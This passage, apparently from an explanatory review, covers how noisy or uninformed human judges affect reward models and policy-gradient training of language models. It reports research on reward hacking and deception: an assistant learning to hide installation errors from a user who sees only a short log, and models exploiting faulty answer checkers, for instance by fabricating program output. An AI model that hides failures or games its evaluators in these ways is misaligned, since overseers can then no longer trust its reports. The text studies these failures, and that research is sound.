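Both panels nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order. A model's place depends on its average result over thousands of comparisons, so a reversal in its favour cancels one against it. Switching panels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, too little to change the order. This was partly luck, because two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that switching panels would move at least one model in 28% of six-model rankings and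 86% of ten-model rankings.

The choice of judges affects a reward network more than a win rate, because the network learns from individual comparisons which features of an answer go with winning. Suppose experts prefer a model's answer in the 60 of 100 comparisons where it is more accurate, and crowdworkers prefer it in a different but overlapping set of 60 where it reads more smoothly. The win rate is 60% with both panels, but a network will learn to reward accuracy from the experts' labels and smoothness from the crowdworkers'.

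Jha did not train any reward networks, and offers this consequence only as a conjecture. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related result from initial experiments, in which reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Those experiments did not compare lay judges with experts.

### Medical and legal advice

Lack of knowledge should matter most when the quality of an answer depends on facts the reader doesn't have. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, a language model now long out of date, answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public ten questions each. They paired each question with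 a doctor's answer, an accurate answer from the model or an inaccurate one from the model, and didn't name the source.

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

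One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the surgery is for something else and the usual treatment is a drain. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who knows no medicine could easily mistake that answer for caution.

The table's false positive rate of 87% rests on a loose definition of "inaccurate", which included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. The physicians may also have been too harsh. Three of the four later graded the doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from the AI, and they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The study is therefore better evidence that lay readers barely distinguished answers that experts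 approved from answers that experts doubted than it is for the 87% figure.

The doctors probably scored low partly because of how they wrote. Some of their answers were terse and full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, finds that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians who checked the content found occasional inaccuracies and a small number of potentially harmful answers.

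Other medical studies suggest that what lay judges notice depends on the case. In *But it sounded confident*, participants largely agreed with a chatbot's accurate advice, but their response to inaccurate advice varied by scenario, from strong scepticism to notable agreement. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors scored the chatbots' answers significantly higher for accuracy than for other qualities. Scores from patients' relatives did not differ significantly between qualities, as might happen if they were rating a general impression. The two groups filled in different questionnaires, so the contrast is only suggestive.

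A panel of patients did much better in one part of *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a study of chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general information, the panel trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians'. When the messages involved medical decisions, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7% for the physicians'. The panel also found the chatbot's replies on medical decisions much less complete. They may have noticed that advice was missing, which a reader can sometimes do without knowing what the advice should have been.

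Doctors don't always agree on which answers contain factual errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience judge two answers to each of 70 questions sent to a hospital's drug information service, one from the service and one from ChatGPT 3.5. The physicians agreed almost perfectly that the service's answers were better (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943), but they agreed much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.486). Judges who prefer the same answer, even if they are doctors, therefore haven't necessarily found the same faults.

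*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared legal advice from GPT-4o and British lawyers on 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Lay people could tell the two sources apart but were still more willing, on a scale from 1 to 9, to act on the language model's advice. These ratings are close to what a product's thumbs-up button measures, but they don't show whether people preferred the model's advice because it was better or because they missed its errors.

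### Translations from a language the judge cannot read

Translation allows a cleaner test because researchers can plant errors and ask people how well they know the source language. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations, and two of the translations were wrong. Visitors rated each translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and said how confident they were.

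One message said that the woman had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages." The two pictures showed a floor covered in characters and a wall of handwritten notes. The translation wrongly matched the wall, and someone reading only the English could not have detected the error.

The 36 visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed all three types of error. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not errors of meaning. The 63 who knew none showed no detectable sign of noticing either, although English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the researchers checked their materials. Only about 21 people without Spanish saw each type of error, so the study could have missed a modest ability to detect them. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation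 was misleading. The type of error had no significant effect on anyone's confidence.

Visitors learned after each choice whether they had been right. Those who had seen misleading translations were then slightly less willing to use the translator again than those who had seen harmless errors of meaning (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). This suggests that people can learn about an invisible error from its consequences, but a rating collected as soon as the translation appears comes too early to reflect them.

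*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) is the best counter-evidence. Of 333 translation errors that evaluators had reported, 325 seemed to be identifiable from the translated text alone, including 143 of the 149 major ones. A passage often contradicts itself or stops making sense when one sentence is wrong. But an error looks easier to spot once somebody has found it, and the museum visitors missed even errors that were visible in the English. The study is a good reason to show judges more than one sentence, but it is less informative about how often they would catch an error like the missing "not" in the warranty translation, where the English sentence still makes sense.

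### Wording as a clue

People who can't check an answer often look for clues in how it is written. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study based on interviews with ChatGPT users, most participants thought they could generally identify wrong answers, especially on familiar subjects. One participant sometimes recognised an error because "that was a weird way to say it". But a fluent language model can make errors without odd wording, and this clue doesn't help people catch those.

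A model's stated confidence is not a reliable clue either. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how sure they were of their answers. In random pairs of one correct and one fabricated answer, the correct one had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time, so a reader would have done better to trust the less confident answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a set of biographical claims. Confidence averaged 0.92 for claims the evidence supported and 0.83 for claims it contradicted, though only five claims were contradicted. A lay reader would still have seen high confidence in both groups.

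Polite wording can also hide a correction from lay judges. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a language model's reply to each one. The replies differed in how directly they disagreed and whether they mixed disagreement with affirmation. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was wrong. A lay judge may therefore approve a reply without understanding whether it confirms or corrects a claim.

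### Where lay judges can see what matters

A lay judge's lack of expertise matters less when the quality being judged is visible in the output. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, had 12 people teach a simulated robot arm three features: its height above a table, whether it was over a laptop, and how close it was to a person. To teach the laptop feature, for example, they dragged the arm from above the laptop to a safe distance instead of giving scores. The feature's value should fall with each position along the path, so a path of 30 positions implies 435 pairwise comparisons.

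Each person recorded ten such paths per feature. After they taught the robot, its error was far lower than an untrained network's and not significantly different from its error after the researchers taught it. With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues expect there is one. The novices all had technical backgrounds. They were non-experts only in the teaching method, and they could see where the laptop was.

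Empathy is a harder case because it is not obvious who the expert is. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions about the support, such as whether it validated the person's feelings.

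The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. The median was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and a language model, and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts and one crowdworker considered this dismissive, but the other three crowdworkers thought it validated the speaker's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Averaging several crowdworkers' scores did not close the gap, as one would expect if much of the difference were systematic.

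The crowdworkers did well on one question, whether a reply expressed warmth or concern. Warmth is usually visible in the words, and the crowdworkers agreed with the experts about it (0.70) more closely than the experts agreed with one another (0.35 to 0.56).

For one set of conversations, the people who had received the support also rated it. On six of nine questions, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). If the aim is for people to feel supported, their own ratings are arguably the right standard. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both gave generous scores, so the match may not show that crowdworkers understood the recipients better. Even so, not every departure from expert opinion is an error, because recipients have some authority on whether a message was comforting, though not on questions such as whether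 a drug is safe.

### When two outputs draw the same judgements

Sometimes the labels contain nothing that could reveal the judge's mistake. The English-only rater, for example, approves the warranty translation that has lost the "not" (B) exactly as often as the correct one (C). Suppose an engineer tries to work out from these ratings which of the two is better. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the ratings = odds before × P(ratings | C is better) / P(ratings | B is better)

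The rater would behave the same way whichever translation was faithful, so the ratings are equally probable in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a million ratings would not change the odds that either translation is the faithful one.

Even a faint clue would change this. If the rater approved C 71% of the time and B 70% of the time, about 17,000 ratings of each would make the gap twice its standard error. That is a lot of ratings for one pair of sentences, but it is possible, and a network could combine the evidence from many similar pairs, which wouldn't help if the approval rates were identical.

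A reward network might still rank C above B because of something it learned from other examples. Its input can include the German sentence, even though the rater can't read it. If raters notice a missing "not" when the result is absurd, such as a warranty that covers deliberate damage, the network may learn that dropping the German "nicht" lowers approval, and apply this to the battery. But the ratings of B and C count against that ranking, because equal approval rates push the network's two scores together.

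### Judges who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises when a judge would understand an error but never sees it. For example, a software assistant may run dozens of commands in the background and show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from a judge who sees only part of what the AI did.

In their model, the person sees an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the average value of the possibilities. If G is the true value of a sequence of events, the value the person attaches to observation o is

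V(o) = Σ P(events | o) × G(events)

where P is the person's belief. The person then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry model, with V in place of the true value. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF therefore learns how good each outcome looks to the person, and trains the policy to maximise that.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software called CUDA and can choose to hide any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the user values skipping at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −8 (these numbers are invented). A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure will rate that log at −0.8. The assistant then scores higher by hiding the error than by showing it, although the user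 would consider a hidden failure worse. Showing the error scores higher only if the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 62.5%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation shows no message by default, and the assistant can add a long log that the user would prefer not to read. If the user tends to assume that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to add the log.

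Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Neither requires any intention on the system's part. They also prove that, when each outcome always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by appearances but not in reality must show at least one of them. The reason is simple accounting. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

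The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is best. It must therefore either increase the person's overestimates, which is deceptive inflation, or reduce their underestimates while lowering the true value, which is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues show that even an engineer who knows exactly what the person believes cannot always recover the true values from the person's judgements. Any change to the values that averages out to zero under the person's beliefs, for every observation, leaves all of the person's choices unchanged, so if the task allows such a change, the comparisons cannot rule it out.

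The warranty rater fits this description because they can't read the German on screen. Suppose they think any fluent translation is equally likely to be faithful or to reverse the meaning. If a faithful translation is worth 10 and a reversed one −10, every fluent translation has an expected value of 0, and the same is true if the values are swapped. So a rater who wanted faithful translations and one who wanted reversed ones would compare fluent translations in the same way. Everyone knows the rater wants faithful ones, but the comparisons don't show this, and knowing it isn't enough for the network to identify which translations are faithful.

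In other cases, such as the example with the long log, the person's choices and beliefs together contain enough information to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person in four variants of their two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the person's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because under their theory the values in that case were still ambiguous.

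The simulated person's beliefs were known exactly, but with real people, an engineer would have to estimate what each judge assumes about the part they cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this estimate cause only small errors in the recovered values, if there is no ambiguity to begin with.

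## How does policy-gradient training respond to noisy and skewed feedback?

Policy-gradient training makes outputs more probable in proportion to the reward they received, so judges' errors in the reward affect the policy. Random and systematic errors have very different effects, as an example with two translations shows.

### The gradient from one judged output

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y in answer to a request, and r(y) the reward a judge gives that output. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible outputs. When the policy's parameters θ change, only the probabilities change, so the slope of the expected reward is

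Σ ∇π(y) r(y)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because it would take a judgement of every possible output. But the slope of a logarithm, ∇log π(y), equals ∇π(y) / π(y). Writing π(y) ∇log π(y) in place of ∇π(y) turns the sum into an average over the outputs the policy actually produces:

∇E[r] = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

In REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, the policy produces one output, someone judges it, and the program changes the parameters by α r(y) ∇log π(y), where α is the step size. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes this output more probable, and the reward r(y) determines how far to go. A single update may be badly off, but the average update points the right way as long as the judgements are right on average.

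### Why a uniformly harsh rater does no harm

Suppose the program subtracts a fixed number b, called a baseline, from every reward. The average update then changes by b times the average of ∇log π(y), and that average is zero:

E[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, which is also why the COACH derivation described earlier could replace the total reward with the advantage.

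A rater who takes one star off every output is in effect subtracting a baseline, which does not change what the policy learns on average. The baseline can differ between requests, as long as it does not depend on the output. For example, if a rater dislikes legal texts and marks down every translation of them by the same amount, the policy still learns which translations are better.

The argument fails if a rater is so harsh that every translation, good or bad, gets one star, because the ratings then no longer differ. It also fails if the harshness depends on the output. A rater who marks down stiff wording lowers the ratings of some translations of a sentence and not others, and no baseline can correct for that.

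### The faithful translation against the fluent one

Suppose there are only two possible translations of the German warranty sentence: A, which is stiff but faithful, and B, which is fluent but has lost the "not". A has a true reward of 1 and B a true reward of 0. One parameter z, called a logit, sets the probability of A to p = σ(z), and B gets the rest. The slope of log p is 1 − p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p, so the expected gradient is

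p × r(A) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × r(B) × (−p) = p (1 − p) (r(A) − r(B))

If the policy initially produces each translation half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the true gradient is 0.25. With imperfect judges, the approval rates replace the true rewards. The last column of the table gives the number of updates until one translation reaches a probability of 90%, if every update uses the expected gradient and a step size of 1.

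| Judge | Approves A | Approves B | Expected gradient | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 13, towards A |
| Right, but with 30% of judgements flipped at random | 70% | 30% | 0.10 | 33, towards A |
| English-only rater | 60% | 70% | −0.025 | 133, towards B |

Randomly flipped judgements weaken the gradient on average but don't change its direction. If a share f of judgements is flipped, the gap between the average rewards for good and bad answers is multiplied by 1 − 2f. The policy therefore still learns to prefer good answers, but more slowly, as long as f is below one half.

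The English-only rater's gradient points the wrong way and, as with the approval rates earlier, more ratings only make the wrong conclusion more certain. Although the rater only slightly prefers B, the gradient stays negative as long as the policy produces both translations, so with enough training the policy produces the wrong one almost every time.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for language models. It defines J as the share of correct outputs that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. If J is positive, training eliminates wrong outputs, and the judge's errors affect only how long this takes. If J is negative, wrong outputs replace correct ones. In the table, J is 1, 0.4 and −0.1. The theory assumes one acceptance rate for all correct outputs and another for all wrong ones, but people seldom judge this consistently.

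### The price of random error

Random error increases the number of ratings needed to estimate the gradient reliably. One way to measure this effect is to count the ratings needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated gradient to half the gradient's magnitude. The estimate then has the right sign about 98% of the time.

When 30% of judgements are flipped and there is no baseline, each rating contributes +0.5 if the judge approves A, −0.5 if the judge approves B, and 0 otherwise. These contributions have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.115, so reaching a standard error of 0.05, half the mean, takes 0.115 / 0.05², or 46 ratings. With a baseline of 0.5, a disapproval also contributes, by making the output less probable. Each rating then contributes +0.25 or −0.25, the variance falls to 0.0525, and the same standard error takes 21 ratings. If the judge is always right, reaching a standard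 error of at most half the mean takes four ratings without the baseline and one with it.

The right baseline matters more when scores are far from zero. If an accurate judge added ten points to every score, giving 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the expected gradient would still be 0.25, but estimating it this well without a baseline would take about 1,760 ratings. A uniform shift is therefore harmless only if the program removes the added noise, which a baseline does.

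Learning also takes more ratings as the policy improves. Once the policy produces A 90% of the time, it rarely tries B, so the same precision takes about 65 ratings with the baseline of 0.5, up from 21.

### A translation system trained on simulated ratings

A real translation system chooses among far more than two options. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber calculate that a twenty-word sentence, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁹⁴ possible translations. The system in their experiments tried one of them and received one score.

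They used an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. Beside the translation system, they trained a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from the source sentence and the words translated so far. Its prediction V serves as a baseline for the next word, so the update is

Σₜ ( R − V(words before t) ) ∇log π(word t | words before t)

where R is the rating of the finished translation. If a promising sentence ends up with a poor score, the words chosen after the promising beginning become less probable.

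Nguyen and colleagues first trained systems for German and Chinese on translated TED talks, with about 190,000 sentence pairs for each language. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once and received a score for each translation, but no reference translation to learn from. The score was sentence-level BLEU, computed by a program as a stand-in for an expert's rating. With undistorted scores, the average sentence score rose by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese on a 100-point scale. They then distorted the scores in three ways to imitate human raters.

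| Distortion | What happens to the true score | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Rounded to a fixed number of levels | None with six or more levels; with two levels, scores still rose by at least a point |
| Variable | Random error added, mostly to middling scores | None at about 20% of the variance in real ratings; about 30% smaller at the full variance |
| Skewed | Raised to a power, above 1 for harsh raters and below 1 for generous ones | At least 90% of it remained in most cases; up to 35% lost with the harshest raters |

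The harshest raters raised scores to the fourth power. This turns 0.3 into 0.008 and 0.4 into 0.026, so a difference of 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.02. The system still learned because the better translation still scored higher, but the signal was much weaker. The results for coarse scores suggest that a six-point scale is precise enough for a product, since finer distinctions did not help here.

Variance in the ratings did the most harm. Nguyen and colleagues based their estimate of realistic variance on ratings of 7,200 sentences by non-experts on Mechanical Turk. The raters agreed about very good and very bad translations but not about middling ones. A translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one rater. Nguyen and colleagues write in their introduction that realistic noise does not significantly reduce the final results, which is hard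 to reconcile with a loss of about 30% at the level of variance measured in people. At even higher variance, the systems still improved, but by much less.

The training used only simulated raters, and they were better informed than many lay judges. The Mechanical Turk workers had a correct reference translation, so they could have spotted a missing "not". Each distortion depended only on the translation's true score, so two equally good translations had the same expected rating, however fluent they were. The study therefore shows that policy gradients can cope with vague, variable and harsh raters, but it did not test raters who prefer fluent but wrong translations.

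The measure of success was also generous, because over 95% of the sentences in the rating stage had appeared in the earlier training. On unseen sentences, training on undistorted scores improved BLEU by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 for training on the reference translations.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, found a similar effect in a simple simulation. A program learned to collect three coins and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, receiving one score per attempt on a scale of four or six levels. It fitted a reward function to the scores and used REINFORCE to train a policy on that function. Learning slowed as the researchers replaced a larger share of the scores with random ones. Replacing 10% of scores this way shrinks every difference between average scores by 10%, so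 the formula predicts slower learning.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Much recent work on language models dispenses with the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

as the reward for answer i. The group's average serves as the baseline. It includes the answer's own reward, which a baseline should not depend on, but this turns out not to matter. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group average is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each answer with the average of the others.

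Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. It corrects for raters who use only part of the scale, since halving every difference also halves the standard deviation, but it does not help with a rater who prefers the wrong answers. Rad and colleagues show that it turns the gap J into J divided by the standard deviation. Because the standard deviation is always positive, the sign of the gap stays the same. For the English-only rater, the gap changes from −0.1 to about −0.21, and the policy still moves towards the wrong translation.

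Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small score differences when the answers to a prompt are nearly equal in quality. Suppose seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth gets slightly more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, whether it led by a full point or by a hundredth of a point. If the scores are averages over a small number of people, a lead of a hundredth may only reflect who happened to respond, yet the update is just as large as for a full-point lead. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that updates are noisiest on prompts where rewards vary least.

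A reward network produces this sort of fine-grained, slightly unreliable score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that training with such scores worked better without dividing by the group's standard deviation, while the division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were exact and either 0 or 1. The small effect in mathematics fits the arithmetic. With two possible scores, such as thumbs up or down, and groups of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.35 and the largest is 0.53, so the division can strengthen one group's updates relative to another's by at most about half.

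An extreme score causes the opposite problem. Suppose four of eight answers deserve a 1 and four deserve a 0, but a faulty reward network gives one of the bad answers a 50. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 16, and the gap in advantage between a good answer and the remaining bad ones falls from 2 to 0.06. Training also makes the good answers less probable, because their scores are now below average. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that a large enough error in one reward erases the contrast between all the others. A five-star scale limits this risk by capping each rating at five.

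### How much random error language models tolerate

Most recent experiments on reward errors use a program as the judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares a model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on tests. Researchers can add errors deliberately and measure the damage against the true result. These experiments show how training responds to known kinds of errors, but not which errors people make.

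Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, and flipped some of the test results. As the theory predicts, the model improved when J was above zero and got worse when it was below. The theory also predicts that errors delay learning without changing the final result, but the model trained with errors didn't catch up within the two passes of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were approvals of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. A delay lowers the final score if training stops at a fixed time, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the loss permanent.

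*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared two kinds of random flip, also on Python problems. One reversed the results of every answer in a group, as a judge might after misreading the instructions for one question. The other reversed the results of individual answers, which is closer to ordinary slips.

Reversing up to 30% of whole groups did little damage. With 20% reversed, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without errors, and with 30%, within about two points. At 40%, its score dropped substantially. These estimates are quite uncertain, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of almost three points. The program also never altered the penalty for answers without a proper code block, so part of the training signal stayed free of errors.

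Reversing the rewards for individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the model's best score was 86.4% with individual reversals, 89.1% with group reversals and 90.0% without errors. A second model showed the same pattern, though some of these settings had only one run. A likely reason is that individual reversals create false differences between answers that are all correct. When all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being reversed on its own, 57% of such groups will contain at least one reversal, which GRPO will treat as a real difference in quality.

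Other results differ widely. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, as described by Gupta and Joshi, one model trained with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. A different model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In work by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, although part of this may be due to an unusual training set-up. The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much random error a given model will tolerate.

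Some of the apparent tolerance may not come from learning from the rewards. In one experiment described in the survey, entirely random rewards improved a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero and an expected gradient of zero, so the improvement must have another source, and researchers disagree about what it is. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the model's training data, and another is that a limit on the size of updates strengthened behaviors the model already had. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so their findings about tolerance may not apply to other models.

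### Errors that repeat

These experiments redraw the flips each time, so the same answer may be wrongly rejected on one attempt and correctly accepted on the next. A wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so averaging over many attempts does not remove the error.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tests errors of this kind. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang checked that answer key and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several correct answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave results 8 to 10 points below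 training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

The wrong answers came from the same model before training, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. During training, the model received 149% more reward on average from the wrong answer key than from the correct one. A lay judge who finds the model's typical mistakes plausible would reward them in much the same way.

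Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using 600 questions from a dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries. They found mistakes in 62% of the human-written entries and corrected them. Across five models, training on the original entries gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. The people who made these mistakes were writing answers rather than judging them, but this is still the most direct evidence here that natural human error does more harm than random flips would suggest.

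With half the answer key wrong, none of the five GRPO variants that Zhu and Kang tried did noticeably better than the original. The variants included one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and one that corrects for known error rates.

A reward network can turn a random error into a repeated one. If a contractor presses the wrong key while judging an unusual answer, and no one else judges anything similar, the network may learn to give a high score every time the policy produces an answer of that kind. Many judgements of similar outputs protect against this, because the network then fits their average.

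### When the policy can seek out the judge's mistakes

Repeated errors are most dangerous when the policy can produce more of the outputs that trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced one fault at a time into the program that checked the answers.

Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning. So did a fault that rejected correct answers written in a particular format. The models stopped using the format and then learned normally. Faults that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage:

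- When the program accepted answers that were close to correct, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. After about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so there were hardly any differences in reward left to learn from.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word and mostly still did the sum properly. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% without a fault.
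- When it accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to what the models learned along with each. Models could add an opening word and still do the arithmetic, but they pretended to run a program instead of doing it. The damage from a fault depended on how often the models produced the trigger at the start and how much more reward they got for doing so.

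The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. Training could collapse completely even when the program at first accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, accepting near misses on both sides of the correct answer only halted progress, while accepting them on just one side produced fewer errors but led to collapse. Results were similar without the division by the standard deviation. The faults were artificial and the task was arithmetic, so the results do not show how often real judges would cause a collapse. But they add to the evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed sample of outputs can be misleading.

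The results also suggest that the English-only rater's dislike of stiff wording may not be a serious problem by itself. If the policy can also produce translation C, which is fluent and correct, it can learn to avoid stiff wording and still be faithful, much as the models learned to avoid the rejected format. But the rater approves C and the fluent error B equally often, so the ratings don't favour C. Rad and colleagues show that when several correct outputs earn the same expected reward, training comes to favour whichever was most probable at the start. The same mathematics applies to B and C because the rater rewards them equally. If the policy's fluent translations drop the "not" more often than they keep it, further training on these ratings will tend to make the error more common.

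## What does a model learn when judges approve errors they cannot detect?

The English-only rater approves the fluent mistranslation B 10 percentage points more often than the faithful translation A, which is enough to teach a policy the mistake. In practice, engineers usually restrain training by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. The penalty limits how much the policy can learn from a judge's mistakes, but also from correct judgements.

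### A penalty for moving away

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used such a penalty when they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. If r(y) is the learned reward for output y, π₀ is the starting model and π is the policy in training, the policy receives

r(y) − λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made an output ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty on that output is 2.3λ. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another.

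Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward network was trained on. The second reason concerns the network's errors on unfamiliar outputs. A judge's mistakes about familiar outputs are already part of the learned reward, and the penalty does not distinguish them from the rest of it.

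The best policy under the penalty has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y) / λ ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, substitute it into the average penalised reward of any policy π, which then becomes

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy scores higher than π*.

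If the starting model produces A and B equally often and the reward is the approval rate, the odds of A against B under the English-only rater are exp(−0.1/λ). The table compares this rater with the judge from the previous section who knows the right answer but gets 30% of judgements wrong at random.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of faithful translations, English-only rater | Share of faithful translations, judge with random errors |
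|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | almost 100% |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy learns nearly everything it can from the second judge, and the first judge's mistake does limited damage. The penalty helps here because the first judge's wrong preference is small (10 points) and the second judge's correct preference is large (40 points). A strong preference for the wrong translation would easily outweigh the same penalty.

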